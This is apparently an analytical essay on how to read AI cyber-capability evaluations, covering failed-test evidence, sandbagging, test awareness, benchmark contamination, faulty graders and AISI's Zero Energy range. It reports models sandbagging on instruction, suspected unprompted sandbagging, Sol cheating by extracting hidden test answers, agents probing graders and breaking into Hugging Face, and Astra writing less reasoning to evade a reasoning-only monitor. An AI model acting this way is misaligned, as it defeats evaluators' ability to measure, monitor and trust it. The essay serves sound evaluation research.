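The bottom row applies to a new model whose predecessor almost had the ability. The evaluator should start with a high probability that the new model has it, and even if the model fails a very good test, there is still a substantial chance that it does.

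The detection rate falls quickly when it depends on several premises. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four hold only 66% of the time. A detection rate of 66% would reduce the 30% to about 13%. A single doubt can matter as much. If an evaluator believes a test would detect 95% of capable models, then learns there is a one-in-five chance that the environment was broken, the detection rate drops to 76% and the remaining probability rises from about 2% to 9%.

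A second failed test helps only if it could have detected a capable model that the first test missed. If a model fails two independent tests that each detect 60% of capable models, the 30% falls to about 6%. If the same missing tool caused both failures, the figure stays at 15%. Similarly, ten failed runs with a poor scaffold limit the success rate the model could have with that scaffold, but they are not ten independent pieces of evidence about its ability.

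### Estimating the detection rate

Evaluators can measure part of the detection rate with a positive control, a test subject already known to have the ability. They give it the same test and see how often it passes. The control might be a stronger model or a human expert working with the same tools and limits. However, a very strong control makes the detection rate look too high, because it will get past obstacles that would stop a model with barely enough skill to be dangerous.

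Retesting an old model with better tools gives another estimate of how much the original test missed. GPT-4 Turbo eventually exploited all the buffer overflows in CyberSecEval 2, so the original test had detected only 5% of what the model could do. Someone who gave the model a 30% chance of being able to exploit a particular flaw should have lowered that figure only to 29% after seeing it fail with the original tools. This is an extreme case from an early period, but it shows that a failure is weak evidence of inability when nobody has worked on the elicitation.

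The number of runs also matters. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten on average, ten runs have about a 65% chance of including at least one success. Evaluators therefore need more runs to detect rare successes than to detect reliable ones.

To narrow down why a model failed, evaluators have to read the failed runs and find where it stopped. An error message from a broken tool points to a faulty environment, and a refusal shows that the model declined the task. If the model tried several sensible approaches and misunderstood the security flaw each time, a lack of skill becomes more likely. But the records can be incomplete. OpenAI reports that when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing from long simulated hacking runs.

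None of these methods gives an exact figure, but an evaluator can report a range. If the evaluator believes the detection rate is between 60% and 95%, a starting probability of 30% that the model has the ability falls to between 2% and 15% after a failed test. Even a range this wide is more useful to a decision-maker than a statement that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability.

### Underperformance on purpose

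Sandbagging needs separate treatment because the usual remedies for poor elicitation may not fix it. A model that is holding back can waste a larger budget or ignore a better tool.

OpenAI has shown that GPT-6 Astra can sandbag when told to. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed the model to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol could do this too, but it did not underperform on a set of 50 programming tasks when told to, whereas Astra did. Evaluators could easily mistake a 16-point fall for the normal difference between a stronger and a weaker model. Reading a model's reasoning is not a sufficient check, since OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

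These experiments measure a capability, because the model was following an instruction, and are no evidence that Astra has underperformed on a hacking test of its own accord. AISI tested a related propensity by placing Astra in a simulated AI company and watching whether it would sabotage safety research without being told to. AISI found no instances of this. Sabotaging research is different from failing a test on purpose, so the result is only mildly reassuring about sandbagging.

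Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of unprompted sandbagging. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on some of OpenAI's biology tests. Among outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. Mowshowitz's best explanation, which is not a finding by OpenAI, is that the model sensed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well, whether or not it made anything like a conscious choice.

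The pattern fits other explanations too. The evaluators used different tasks and possibly different tools, and small declines can occur by chance. Refusals are an obvious candidate because GPT-6 Astra had already refused more than earlier models on some biology tests, and OpenAI adjusted the refusal settings again for GPT-6.2. An evaluator could check this by giving the same questions to a helpful-only version of the model. If the decline disappeared, refusals would be the likely cause. If it remained, the evaluator could compare the model's results on dangerous questions and harmless ones that need the same knowledge. Weaker results on only the dangerous questions would be harder to attribute to a lack of ability.

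The most direct remedy is to fine-tune the model, training it further on correct solutions until it performs the task as well as it can. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known kinds of software flaw, because human experts can supply the solutions. Experts can't do this for skills that humans lack, such as finding a type of vulnerability that nobody has discovered, so a model that was hiding such a skill could continue to hide it.

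### Recognition of tests

Evaluation awareness is common in recent models and seems to be growing. In a simulation of ordinary coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used artificial scenarios and found rates of 41.1% at one setting of reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest. According to Infobae, OpenAI then reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra.

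A model can recognise a test without sandbagging. A capture-the-flag task is hard to mistake for a real situation, and a model that knows it is an exercise may try just as hard or harder. On such a task, awareness undermines a negative result only if it reduces the model's effort. Awareness is a more serious problem in tests of propensity, which try to measure what a model would do if it believed the situation was real. Apollo concluded that, because Astra recognised tests so often and the testing period was so short, its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

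Awareness of being tested could lower a hacking score without deliberate deception. On ExploitGym's hardest tasks, OpenAI found that much of Astra's reasoning about the test concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible. Astra solved 1.3% of the tasks it attempted, so at least some were solvable. A model that decides a task is impossible may give up early and get the same score as if it lacked the skill. Astra's reasoning alone does not establish that it gave up early. An evaluator who has a working solution could tell the model that one exists and see whether its score improves.

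OpenAI tries to identify when a model's awareness of being tested affects the result. It labels any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model "metagaming", and uses the narrower label "oversight gaming" when the model appears to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. A second AI model reads the reasoning and classifies it. OpenAI acknowledges that this classification cannot establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour, because the tested model might have acted the same way without it.

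In 2025, Anthropic tried to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better because it recognized that it was being tested. The model had told its testers that it suspected a test, or refused to continue, in about 13% of cases. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns of activity inside the model that were linked to fake or suspicious content, then ran the tests again. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so awareness accounted for only part of its improvement over them.

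The experiment concerned alignment rather than hacking skill, but evaluators could use the same method on a capability test. If the score rose when they suppressed the signs of awareness, they would have good reason to think that awareness had lowered the model's original score. An unchanged score would count against that explanation, although the evaluators might have suppressed the wrong patterns. A lower score would be hard to interpret, because interfering with a model's internal activity may also damage its skills.

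The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to tell real records of coding work from simulated ones that Astra had produced, and Sol mistook the simulated record for the real one 42.6% of the time. The figure would have been about 50% if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI considers this a better measure of how recognisable its simulation was than how often models mentioned a test. AISI's simulated hacking challenges were apparently less convincing, since Astra often considered that they might be simulations and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies in them.

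### Whether any failure can be evidence of safety

An evaluator can always imagine that a model would have passed a failed test with a better scaffold or a larger budget, or that it was holding back. Barnett and Thiergart come close to concluding that no failure can count as evidence of inability. They argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether an evaluator has elicited a model as well as possible, so a failure is not, on its own, strong evidence that an ability is missing. They also think that more thorough testing cannot solve the problem as long as evaluators judge ability by observed behaviour. A model that narrowly fails every part of a task might pick up what it lacks from information it finds during a real attack.

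A failed test cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. But a failure on a test with a measured detection rate of 95% can lower the probability that the model has the capability from, say, 30% to 2%, and a developer can reasonably act on that difference. The argument against relying on failed tests is strongest where nobody has estimated the detection rate, which is probably true of most published failures.

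Some failed tests are much stronger evidence of inability than others. A single failed run is almost no evidence if the budget was small, the model's default refusals were in place, and nobody has solved the task. A failure deserves much more weight if other systems pass the same test, the model's progress levelled off long before the budget ran out, and a version without refusals did no better. A model that never completed the first step is also further from the ability than one that repeatedly stopped just short of the end. Failing an easy test is stronger evidence than failing a hard one. AISI's early cyber ranges had no active defenders, which made success on them less alarming, but a model that cannot cross an undefended network is unlikely to cross a defended one.

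Even a careful outside evaluator can get a negative result that another test contradicts. Irregular saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, and the model solved none of the seven challenges in its Elite category. Yet in OpenAI's supervised tests, the same model developed working attacks on the official release of a browser and on the core of a hardened operating system. The two organisations chose different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". Irregular also tested the model without access to the public internet, which OpenAI's tests allowed. GPT-6.2 Astra later solved none of Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, as Infobae reports, but that result was evidence only about those challenges under those conditions and did not disprove the successes on other targets.

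The purpose of the test also affects how much elicitation is enough. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart concede that evaluators don't need to find everything a model could ever do, as long as they can get more out of it than attackers can. Evaluators have some advantages, including versions of the model without refusals and the ability to train it further. They can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not outdo a state with its own specialists. They lose most of their advantage if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it for anyone to download and modify, and attackers can then keep improving their tools long after the test.

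Comparisons with human attackers don't help when the concern is a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Such a model might use abilities that no human has elicited, and it would have a reason to hide them during the test.

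## When a success may not show the ability it was meant to test

A successful run shows that the model produced the result the scoring software checks for, but the model may have done so without the ability the evaluator wanted to measure. Contamination may have helped it, or it may have found a shortcut around the task, which counts as cheating if the task forbade it. The scoring software may have given credit for the wrong thing, or the target may have had weaker protections than the evaluator intended. Contamination, cheating and weak targets inflate a score, while faulty scoring can raise or lower it.

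### Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. When *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) introduced the benchmark in May, Mythos Preview fully exploited 18 of its 41 flaws, and no publicly available model fully exploited more than one.

Each task gives the model an old version of V8, a description of a known flaw and the patch that fixed it. The model has to write an exploit, and software checks 16 stages of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choosing. OpenAI's score combines five attempts at each flaw, and one attempt that reaches the last stage earns full marks for that flaw. A score of 100% therefore means that Astra reached the last stage at least once for each of the 41 flaws.

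OpenAI suspects that contamination inflated Astra's ExploitBench score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw. It then recalled a different known flaw in V8, sketched an exploit technique based on it, and used that technique to run its own code. ExploitBench's final check confirms that the model's code ran, but not which flaw the model exploited.

An old version of V8 contains flaws that people found later, and a model trained on the later reports can use them. A single flaw that the model remembers well might work in several of the 41 tasks. OpenAI gives one example but no count, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 100% result depends on recalling known flaws.

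Lee and Brumley designed their grader to resist copying. It runs each submission three times with different memory layouts and fresh secret values, so an address copied from a published exploit fails. In their tests, 429 submissions contained fixed addresses, and none earned credit for them. They claim only that their grader gives no credit for memorisation, not that they have ruled it out. Astra's case shows a gap in that defence, because a model that remembers a method can rebuild it for the current target.

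### Tests newer than the training data

To correct for contamination, OpenAI tested Astra on the 20 serious V8 flaws described earlier, all disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. On this set, Astra ran its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens. OpenAI also reports that Astra discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an exploit. Because nobody had reported these flaws, Astra could not have relied on memory of published reports to exploit them.

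It is harder to say how much contamination inflated the original score of 100%. Infobae's lower figure for Astra on recent V8 flaws, 31.5%, counts single attempts. At that rate, five independent attempts per flaw would include at least one success on up to 85% of the flaws, and ExploitBench gives partial credit for the rest. The scoring rule alone could therefore account for most of the difference.

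Other evaluators have compared old and new tasks under the same rule. *CTFusion* (2026) tests AI agents in live hacking competitions, before anyone has published solutions. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges and 14.4% of an older, widely used set. The live challenges may have been harder, so contamination may explain only part of the gap. A model can also look up an answer during the test. Giving one agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

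*PentestEval* (2025) helps separate a flaw's difficulty from a model's exposure to it by sorting flaws by whether they were disclosed before or after each model's knowledge cutoff. Since the cutoffs differ, the same flaw can come before one model's cutoff and after another's. If models do worse on a group of flaws regardless of the models' cutoffs, the flaws are probably hard. If only the models with earlier cutoffs do worse, less exposure is a better explanation, although the newer models may also be more skilled.

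Recent tasks soon become contaminated. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated hacking tests, notes that Cybench uses competition challenges from 2022 to 2024 to limit the overlap with training data. Models trained since then may well have had solutions to all of them in their training data. OpenAI's refreshed set will have the same problem with any model trained on data from after August 2026.

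Private tasks remain useful tests for longer than public ones because models are less likely to have memorised the answers. SRE-Bench contains 262 compiled programs derived from 19 privately developed ones, and the model must work out how each one functions without its source code. With four attempts each, Astra fully solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. Astra's lead over Sol in this skill is therefore unlikely to come from memorised answers.

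### Whether recalled knowledge should count

An attacker doesn't need an exploit to be original, so an evaluator measuring how dangerous a model is shouldn't automatically discard a success that relied on memory. Whether the success should count depends on what the model remembered.

A model can pass a task by submitting a flag it memorised in training, but a memorised flag is no use to an attacker. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes models that write out an imaginary session with the target, including the target's replies, and then submit such a flag. These runs involve no hacking, and evaluators can prevent them by generating a new flag for every run.

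A remembered exploit for a known flaw is useful against any system whose owner has not installed the fix. The attacker might have found the same exploit online, in which case the model adds less than its score suggests. But many people who can find a published exploit cannot adapt it to a slightly different target, and a model that does this for them gives them a real advantage.

Remembered techniques should count in full, because human specialists also work by applying general patterns to specific code. Lee and Brumley found that the models mostly drew on such patterns, for example how a certain class of flaw usually leads to control of memory, and applied them to the code they were given.

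Under OpenAI's thresholds, an exploit for an old flaw that many systems still have could count towards High. The first Critical condition requires zero-days, so a recalled flaw cannot meet it. Astra's recalled exploit is therefore evidence for High, and the two unreported flaws it found on the refreshed set are some evidence for Critical.

### Graders that credit the wrong result

SEC-bench Pro's grader must decide whether a crash came from the target flaw or something else. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two simple rules for this in *SEC-bench Pro* and found that one attributes too many crashes to the target flaw and the other too few.

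One scoring rule credits any crash. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 42 V8 tasks under this rule, but only 23 of the crashes came from the target flaw. GPT-5.5's score fell less when only crashes from the target flaw counted, from 58 to 49, so the rule inflated the weaker model's score more. A second rule requires the program to crash before the official patch is applied and run cleanly afterward. This rule rejected 204 of 464 valid successes across all models, including 31 of GPT-5.5's 49 on V8. Sometimes the patched program still crashed because of a related flaw that the patch had not fixed.

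Lee and colleagues instead have an AI judge read the output from the vulnerable, patched and latest versions of the software. They report that 99.1% of the successes the judge accepted were valid, that it accepted 97.2% of all valid successes, and that it made no errors on the two browser engines. But OpenAI found the public grader inaccurate on those engines.

These findings may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues checked their judge on earlier models, and a stronger model may reach a flaw by routes that the judge misclassifies. OpenAI gives no error rate, so the size of the problem is unclear. OpenAI's replacement grader uses a second AI agent, which reads the record of the run and checks whether repairing the target source files stops the attack from working. This check is better evidence of the cause than the location of a crash. Scores from the old and new graders are not comparable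 unless OpenAI rescored the older runs.

*CyberEvolver* (2026) describes two scoring faults in CVE-Bench, a set of attacks on web applications. In one, the grader looked for an attack command in a database log without confirming that the database had executed it, which could overstate performance by 32.5%. In the other, the model was supposed to make a web application contact an outside server, but it could pass by contacting that server directly. Success rates fell by 10% when the benchmark's maintainers blocked this. An evaluator can correct the first fault by rescoring saved runs if the records are complete, but must run the model again to correct the second, because the saved runs do not show what the model would have done without the shortcut.

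### Credit only for the intended flaw

In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a model can capture a flag only by running unauthorised code. An AI judge then decides whether the model did so through the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in 898 tasks, and the judge decided that 157 of them were captured through the intended flaw. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 210 and 120.

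Wang and colleagues give two reasons for crediting a model only when it exploits the intended flaw. First, old software often has several flaws, some easier to exploit than the assigned one or already known to the model. Second, requiring a specific flaw lets them compare models on the same problem and helps defenders who want to know how serious a particular flaw is. The rule is a good one for measuring skill at exploit development, because without it a model could score well by using the same easy flaw repeatedly.

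The intended-flaw score understates how dangerous the model is. When Wang and colleagues read the excluded runs, they saw that the model had most often found a more powerful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Less often, the model concluded that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for another. Those runs combine discovery with exploitation, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical condition than the task itself is. Wang and colleagues also consider them an important sign of capability.

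The excluded runs need to be sorted into three kinds before anyone adds them back, and ExploitGym's published counts do not separate them. If the model discovered a flaw during the run, that is evidence of more skill than the task required. If it recalled the flaw, that is evidence that it is a danger to unpatched systems. A trick that works only in the test environment may not be evidence of either.

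### Targets with their defences off

In ExploitGym's main experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of a program in memory. They then turned the defences on and had each model retry the tasks it had solved. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

Part of this fall would have happened even with the defences off, because a model that solves a task once may fail it the next time. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three runs on the flaws it fully exploited. At the same rate on ExploitGym, it would have solved only about 105 of the 157 tasks again with the defences off, and the defences would account for the remaining fall from 105 to 45. Evaluators could measure how much of the fall is due to chance by also repeating the tasks without the defences.

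The 45 successes are better evidence of what the model can do against protected systems, while the other 112 show that it can carry out much of an exploit. Evaluators should therefore confirm the target's settings before they interpret a success. OpenAI's experts did this and found that Astra's first browser exploit worked on a build without some of the usual protections.

### Three time horizons for one model

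METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR's handling of cheating applies equally to cyber tests, although these are not hacking tasks.

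METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs.

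| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes about those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Sol would have failed without cheating |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Sol would have done as well as in its other runs |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Sol would have succeeded without cheating |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 30%, dropping them gives 60%, and counting them as successes gives 80%. A time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so this task is beyond the model's horizon if cheating runs count as failures and within it otherwise.

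METR normally counts cheating as failure. This suits a test of whether the model can do the work as specified, but it probably understates ability, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting cheating as success probably overstates ability. Dropping the runs that involve cheating is fair only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, the remaining runs make it look too capable.

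METR called none of the three estimates robust. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The lowest estimate has the narrowest interval, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for the possibility that the scoring rule is wrong. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview.

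METR used other evidence, namely benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. This inference is reasonable but weaker than a measurement by METR would be, because the scores came from the developer and the trend cannot show whether a particular model has departed from it.

More runs under the same conditions would not show whether the model has the ability, because it could cheat in those too. The evaluator has to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

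In a cyber evaluation, cheating can be evidence of hacking ability. If a model breaks into the grader to steal the answer, the evaluator should record a failure on the assigned task and, separately, a successful attack on the grader. The attack may be harder than the task, as it was when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym evaluation.

### Reading the transcripts

Contamination, cheating and misplaced credit can all produce the same score as a genuine success, so evaluators look for them in the transcript, which records the model's commands, the replies it received and often its written reasoning. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that statistical tests for contamination apply to a whole benchmark and cannot show whether contamination explains a single success, whereas a transcript can show how the model got a particular flag.

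Transcripts can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. In one OpenAI biology test, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, and it was not supposed to know that only one would. Transcripts showed that some early versions of models in Astra's generation had inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has since decided to retire the test.

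Mythos Preview averaged 289 model calls per ExploitGym task, or about 260,000 over the whole benchmark, which is too many for people to read. Wang and colleagues therefore used AI judges and checked them against expert labels on 58 successful runs. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge credited an exploit that had used an unrelated flaw.

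The expert sample included only 28 runs with unrelated flaws. Even the judge that made no mistakes on them could wrongly credit up to 12% of such runs (exact 95% interval). Wang and colleagues used only the Claude judge for Mythos Preview. If it wrongly credited unrelated flaws at the same rate as in the sample (2 in 28), about five of the model's 157 successes were mistakes. Mythos Preview would still lead GPT-5.5 without them.

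Lee and Brumley used fixed rules instead of an AI judge to audit 615 runs. They found 19 serious cases of models trying to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges, and two of models trying to write files where they had no permission. The test environment blocked all these attempts. Blocking a shortcut beforehand is better than finding it in a transcript, because the evaluator can keep the run and doesn't have to guess what the model would have done otherwise.

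Recall is the hardest thing to detect. OpenAI could tell that Astra had recalled the flaw because the model referred to it directly. If the model had used the same knowledge without mentioning it, the transcript might have looked like original work.

Written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence. In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system and told it that a monitor would see only its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and wrote none during some successful attacks at the highest effort settings. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack. Reviewers should therefore start with the model's actions and treat its written reasoning as supporting evidence.

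### Which scores to publish

Readers can learn a lot by comparing ExploitGym results under several scoring rules. All figures below are from Wang and colleagues.

| Model | Captured the flag | Used the intended flaw | Succeeded again with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

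Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 8% in the first column, 31% in the second, and more than a factor of two in the third. The flag counts alone make the two models look nearly equal, but the last column alone doesn't show that GPT-5.5 ran unauthorised code in 210 tasks.

An evaluator still has to choose one rule for the headline score and should explain the choice. The intended-flaw rule is the best of the three for comparing models' skill at developing exploits. To judge whether a model might have crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator should also credit unintended flaws that the model found itself and list recalled ones separately. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results, since a developer that wants a low risk rating could otherwise pick whichever rule gives the lowest score.

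Readers also need to know in how many runs reviewers found cheating or recall, how they looked for it, and how often their method makes mistakes. METR's post on Sol comes close to this standard. It gives all three estimates, examples of the cheating, and the reason its usual rule failed to give a robust result. METR also discloses that OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and says that the review did not change its conclusions. For ExploitGym, OpenAI's safety report on Astra gives only the intended-flaw rate. Adding the number of flags captured would show how often Astra broke in some other way.

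## From test results to attacks on real systems

Even when a model takes over a test network without help from memory or shortcuts, the result is uncertain evidence of how it would do against real targets, which can be harder or easier to attack. A well-run company is harder to attack than most test networks because it has people watching for intruders. But real networks accumulate old machines, forgotten accounts and careless settings, and a company that neglects them may be easier to attack than a test network that specialists built carefully.

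In April 2026, after Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say for sure how it would do against well-defended ones (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). More than a year earlier, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) had criticised capture-the-flag tasks for representing defensive monitoring poorly, and described AISI's work on ranges with defensive tools, varied operating systems and realistic layouts.

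Real networks are often neglected, which is easy to overlook. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of AI systems that defend networks, deliberately includes a weakness in how both its ranges issue digital certificates, because SpecterOps, a security company, had documented it in most real corporate certificate systems. A range without this weakness would be better protected in that respect than the typical company.

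The size of a network also affects how hard it is to attack. *RangeFactory* (2026) automatically joins separate vulnerable systems into networks, and produced 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains. AI systems did noticeably worse at extending an attack than at getting their first foothold, and needed more interaction to cross larger networks. Real corporate networks are often much larger than ranges, so attacking one would probably take more resources and give defenders more chances to notice. However, these ranges contain only publicly known flaws arranged along a single path, while a real network may offer several routes to the same place.

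### What a range needs before a claim follows

A cyber range can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another, so the features it needs depend on the claim an evaluator wants to make.

| Claim about real attacks | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| The model can spread through a network once inside | Linked machines with separate accounts and permissions |
| It can break in from the internet | A starting point outside, with exposed systems as the only way in |
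| It can defeat current protections | The usual protections switched on, recent security updates and no planted weakness |
| It can finish before anyone stops it | Defenders who see alerts and can cut off its access |
| It can break into typical companies | A varied sample of networks, with cloud services, users and old equipment |
| It can cause serious damage | A goal beyond access, such as keeping a service down while its operators try to restore it |

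The last two are especially hard to meet. A sample of typical companies would need many cyber ranges, and a test of serious damage would need operators who fight back. In *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) acknowledge that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding. They are exploring using frontier models in the government's cyber defence. This should show how the models cope with real networks, but it will not directly measure their skill at attack.

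### The Zero Energy study

AISI built Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, to close part of the gap between tests and real systems. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the range's security. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the range's network, which has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Staff log in through a single sign-on system, administrators have a dedicated workstation, and machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic. Endpoint protection, software that looks for malicious activity on each computer, runs automatically.

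The model starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a network connection, but no login details. To succeed, it has to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research part of the network. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password, and here it works as a reusable login, as CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* explains. AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints. This made the test more demanding, since *RangeFactory* found that systems succeeded more often when they had more information about the task.

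AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The model finished all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 of its uninterrupted runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run.

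The five hours in many headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median is a better guide to what one attempt typically takes, but an attacker who can afford a dozen attempts at once might care more about the fastest.

The median run cost roughly $2.30 per million tokens, although the list price for input alone is $8. The most likely explanation is that developers charge less for text a model has already processed, and agents constantly reread the same material. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost about $230, far below the $4,000 maximum that the list prices imply. Many individuals could therefore afford that many tokens, but they would also need access to the model without its safeguards.

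According to AISI's technical report, which Help Net Security quotes, the models designed experiments to test hypotheses about the protected services and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had seen nothing like this on its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. That comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier ranges had planted routes and gave a model less reason to do research. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are better evidence of an advance, since Sol attempted the same range.

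### The wrong starting position

AISI intended the models to have to break into some external machines before they could reach the protected part of the network. An error in the router's configuration let them reach internal servers directly from the starting machine, although they still had no passwords for those servers. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise".

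The successes therefore show what the models could do with internal access, but not how often they would have obtained it. If a model got past the external machines in half its attempts and then finished the attack in 90% of those, it would complete the whole attack 45% of the time. AISI measured only the second stage. In the next version, it plans to strengthen the network's isolation and test starting positions outside and inside the network, which would also measure how often models get past the external machines.

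Diario TI reports that AISI's own checks missed the router error and that the NCSC's design review had found no complete route to the target. "No known attack path" therefore means only that Zero Energy's designers and reviewers did not know of one, and the models may have found other mistakes besides the router error. Still, administrators of real networks make similar mistakes, and finding them is a large part of an attacker's work. The error therefore weakens the claim that the models defeated a hardened network more than the claim that they could defeat an ordinary one.

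### Missing protections and missing people

AISI also had to turn off a group of Windows protections that did not work well on its simulated machines. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps login secrets apart from the rest of the operating system. The models were trying to obtain a login secret, so turning off Credential Guard could have made their task much easier or hardly any easier, depending on how they obtained the secret. AISI could measure the effect by repeating some runs with the protections on, using machines that support them.

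The security updates on the range dated from before September, so the machines lacked about two months of fixes at the time of the test. Many companies take longer than that to install updates, but an evaluator who calls a target hardened should be able to say that its protections are current.

Zero Energy also had no security operations centre, a team that investigates alerts and shuts intruders out. AISI said in April that it wanted to simulate both endpoint detection and real-time incident response, but this range provides only endpoint detection. An attentive team would have plenty of time to react to a 15-hour or 43-hour attack, but a company that leaves its weekend alerts until Monday morning might react too late. According to Diario TI, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects attacks of this kind to be detectable but warns that detection helps only if defenders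 react in time.

The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggest that the missing defenders could make a real difference. The model averaged 100% on narrow tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% on those in evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Evasion, which Zero Energy barely tested, was the one skill in that set where Astra had hardly improved on Sol. The tasks are short, and none of them shows how long a model could stay hidden from competent defenders during a full attack.

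The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud login services, real users or old equipment. AISI calls this unusual today. A more typical network could be harder or easier for the models to attack. A cloud provider may protect its login system better than a company would, but users make mistakes and old equipment often lacks basic protections.

### AISI's minimum and the NCSC's warning

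AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It thinks that better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve the results, and that the models' novel behaviour points to further abilities it did not measure. Haigh warns that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He adds, in remarks reported by Infosecurity Magazine, that they are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

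The two statements are compatible because AISI describes the models' ability and Haigh describes the organisations they might attack. The minimum holds for this network, from this starting position and with no defenders. Nothing in the study supports applying it to real hardened companies, which would imply that GPT-6.2 Astra would break into them more than about 74% of the time, the lower limit of the interval for 12 successes in 12 runs.

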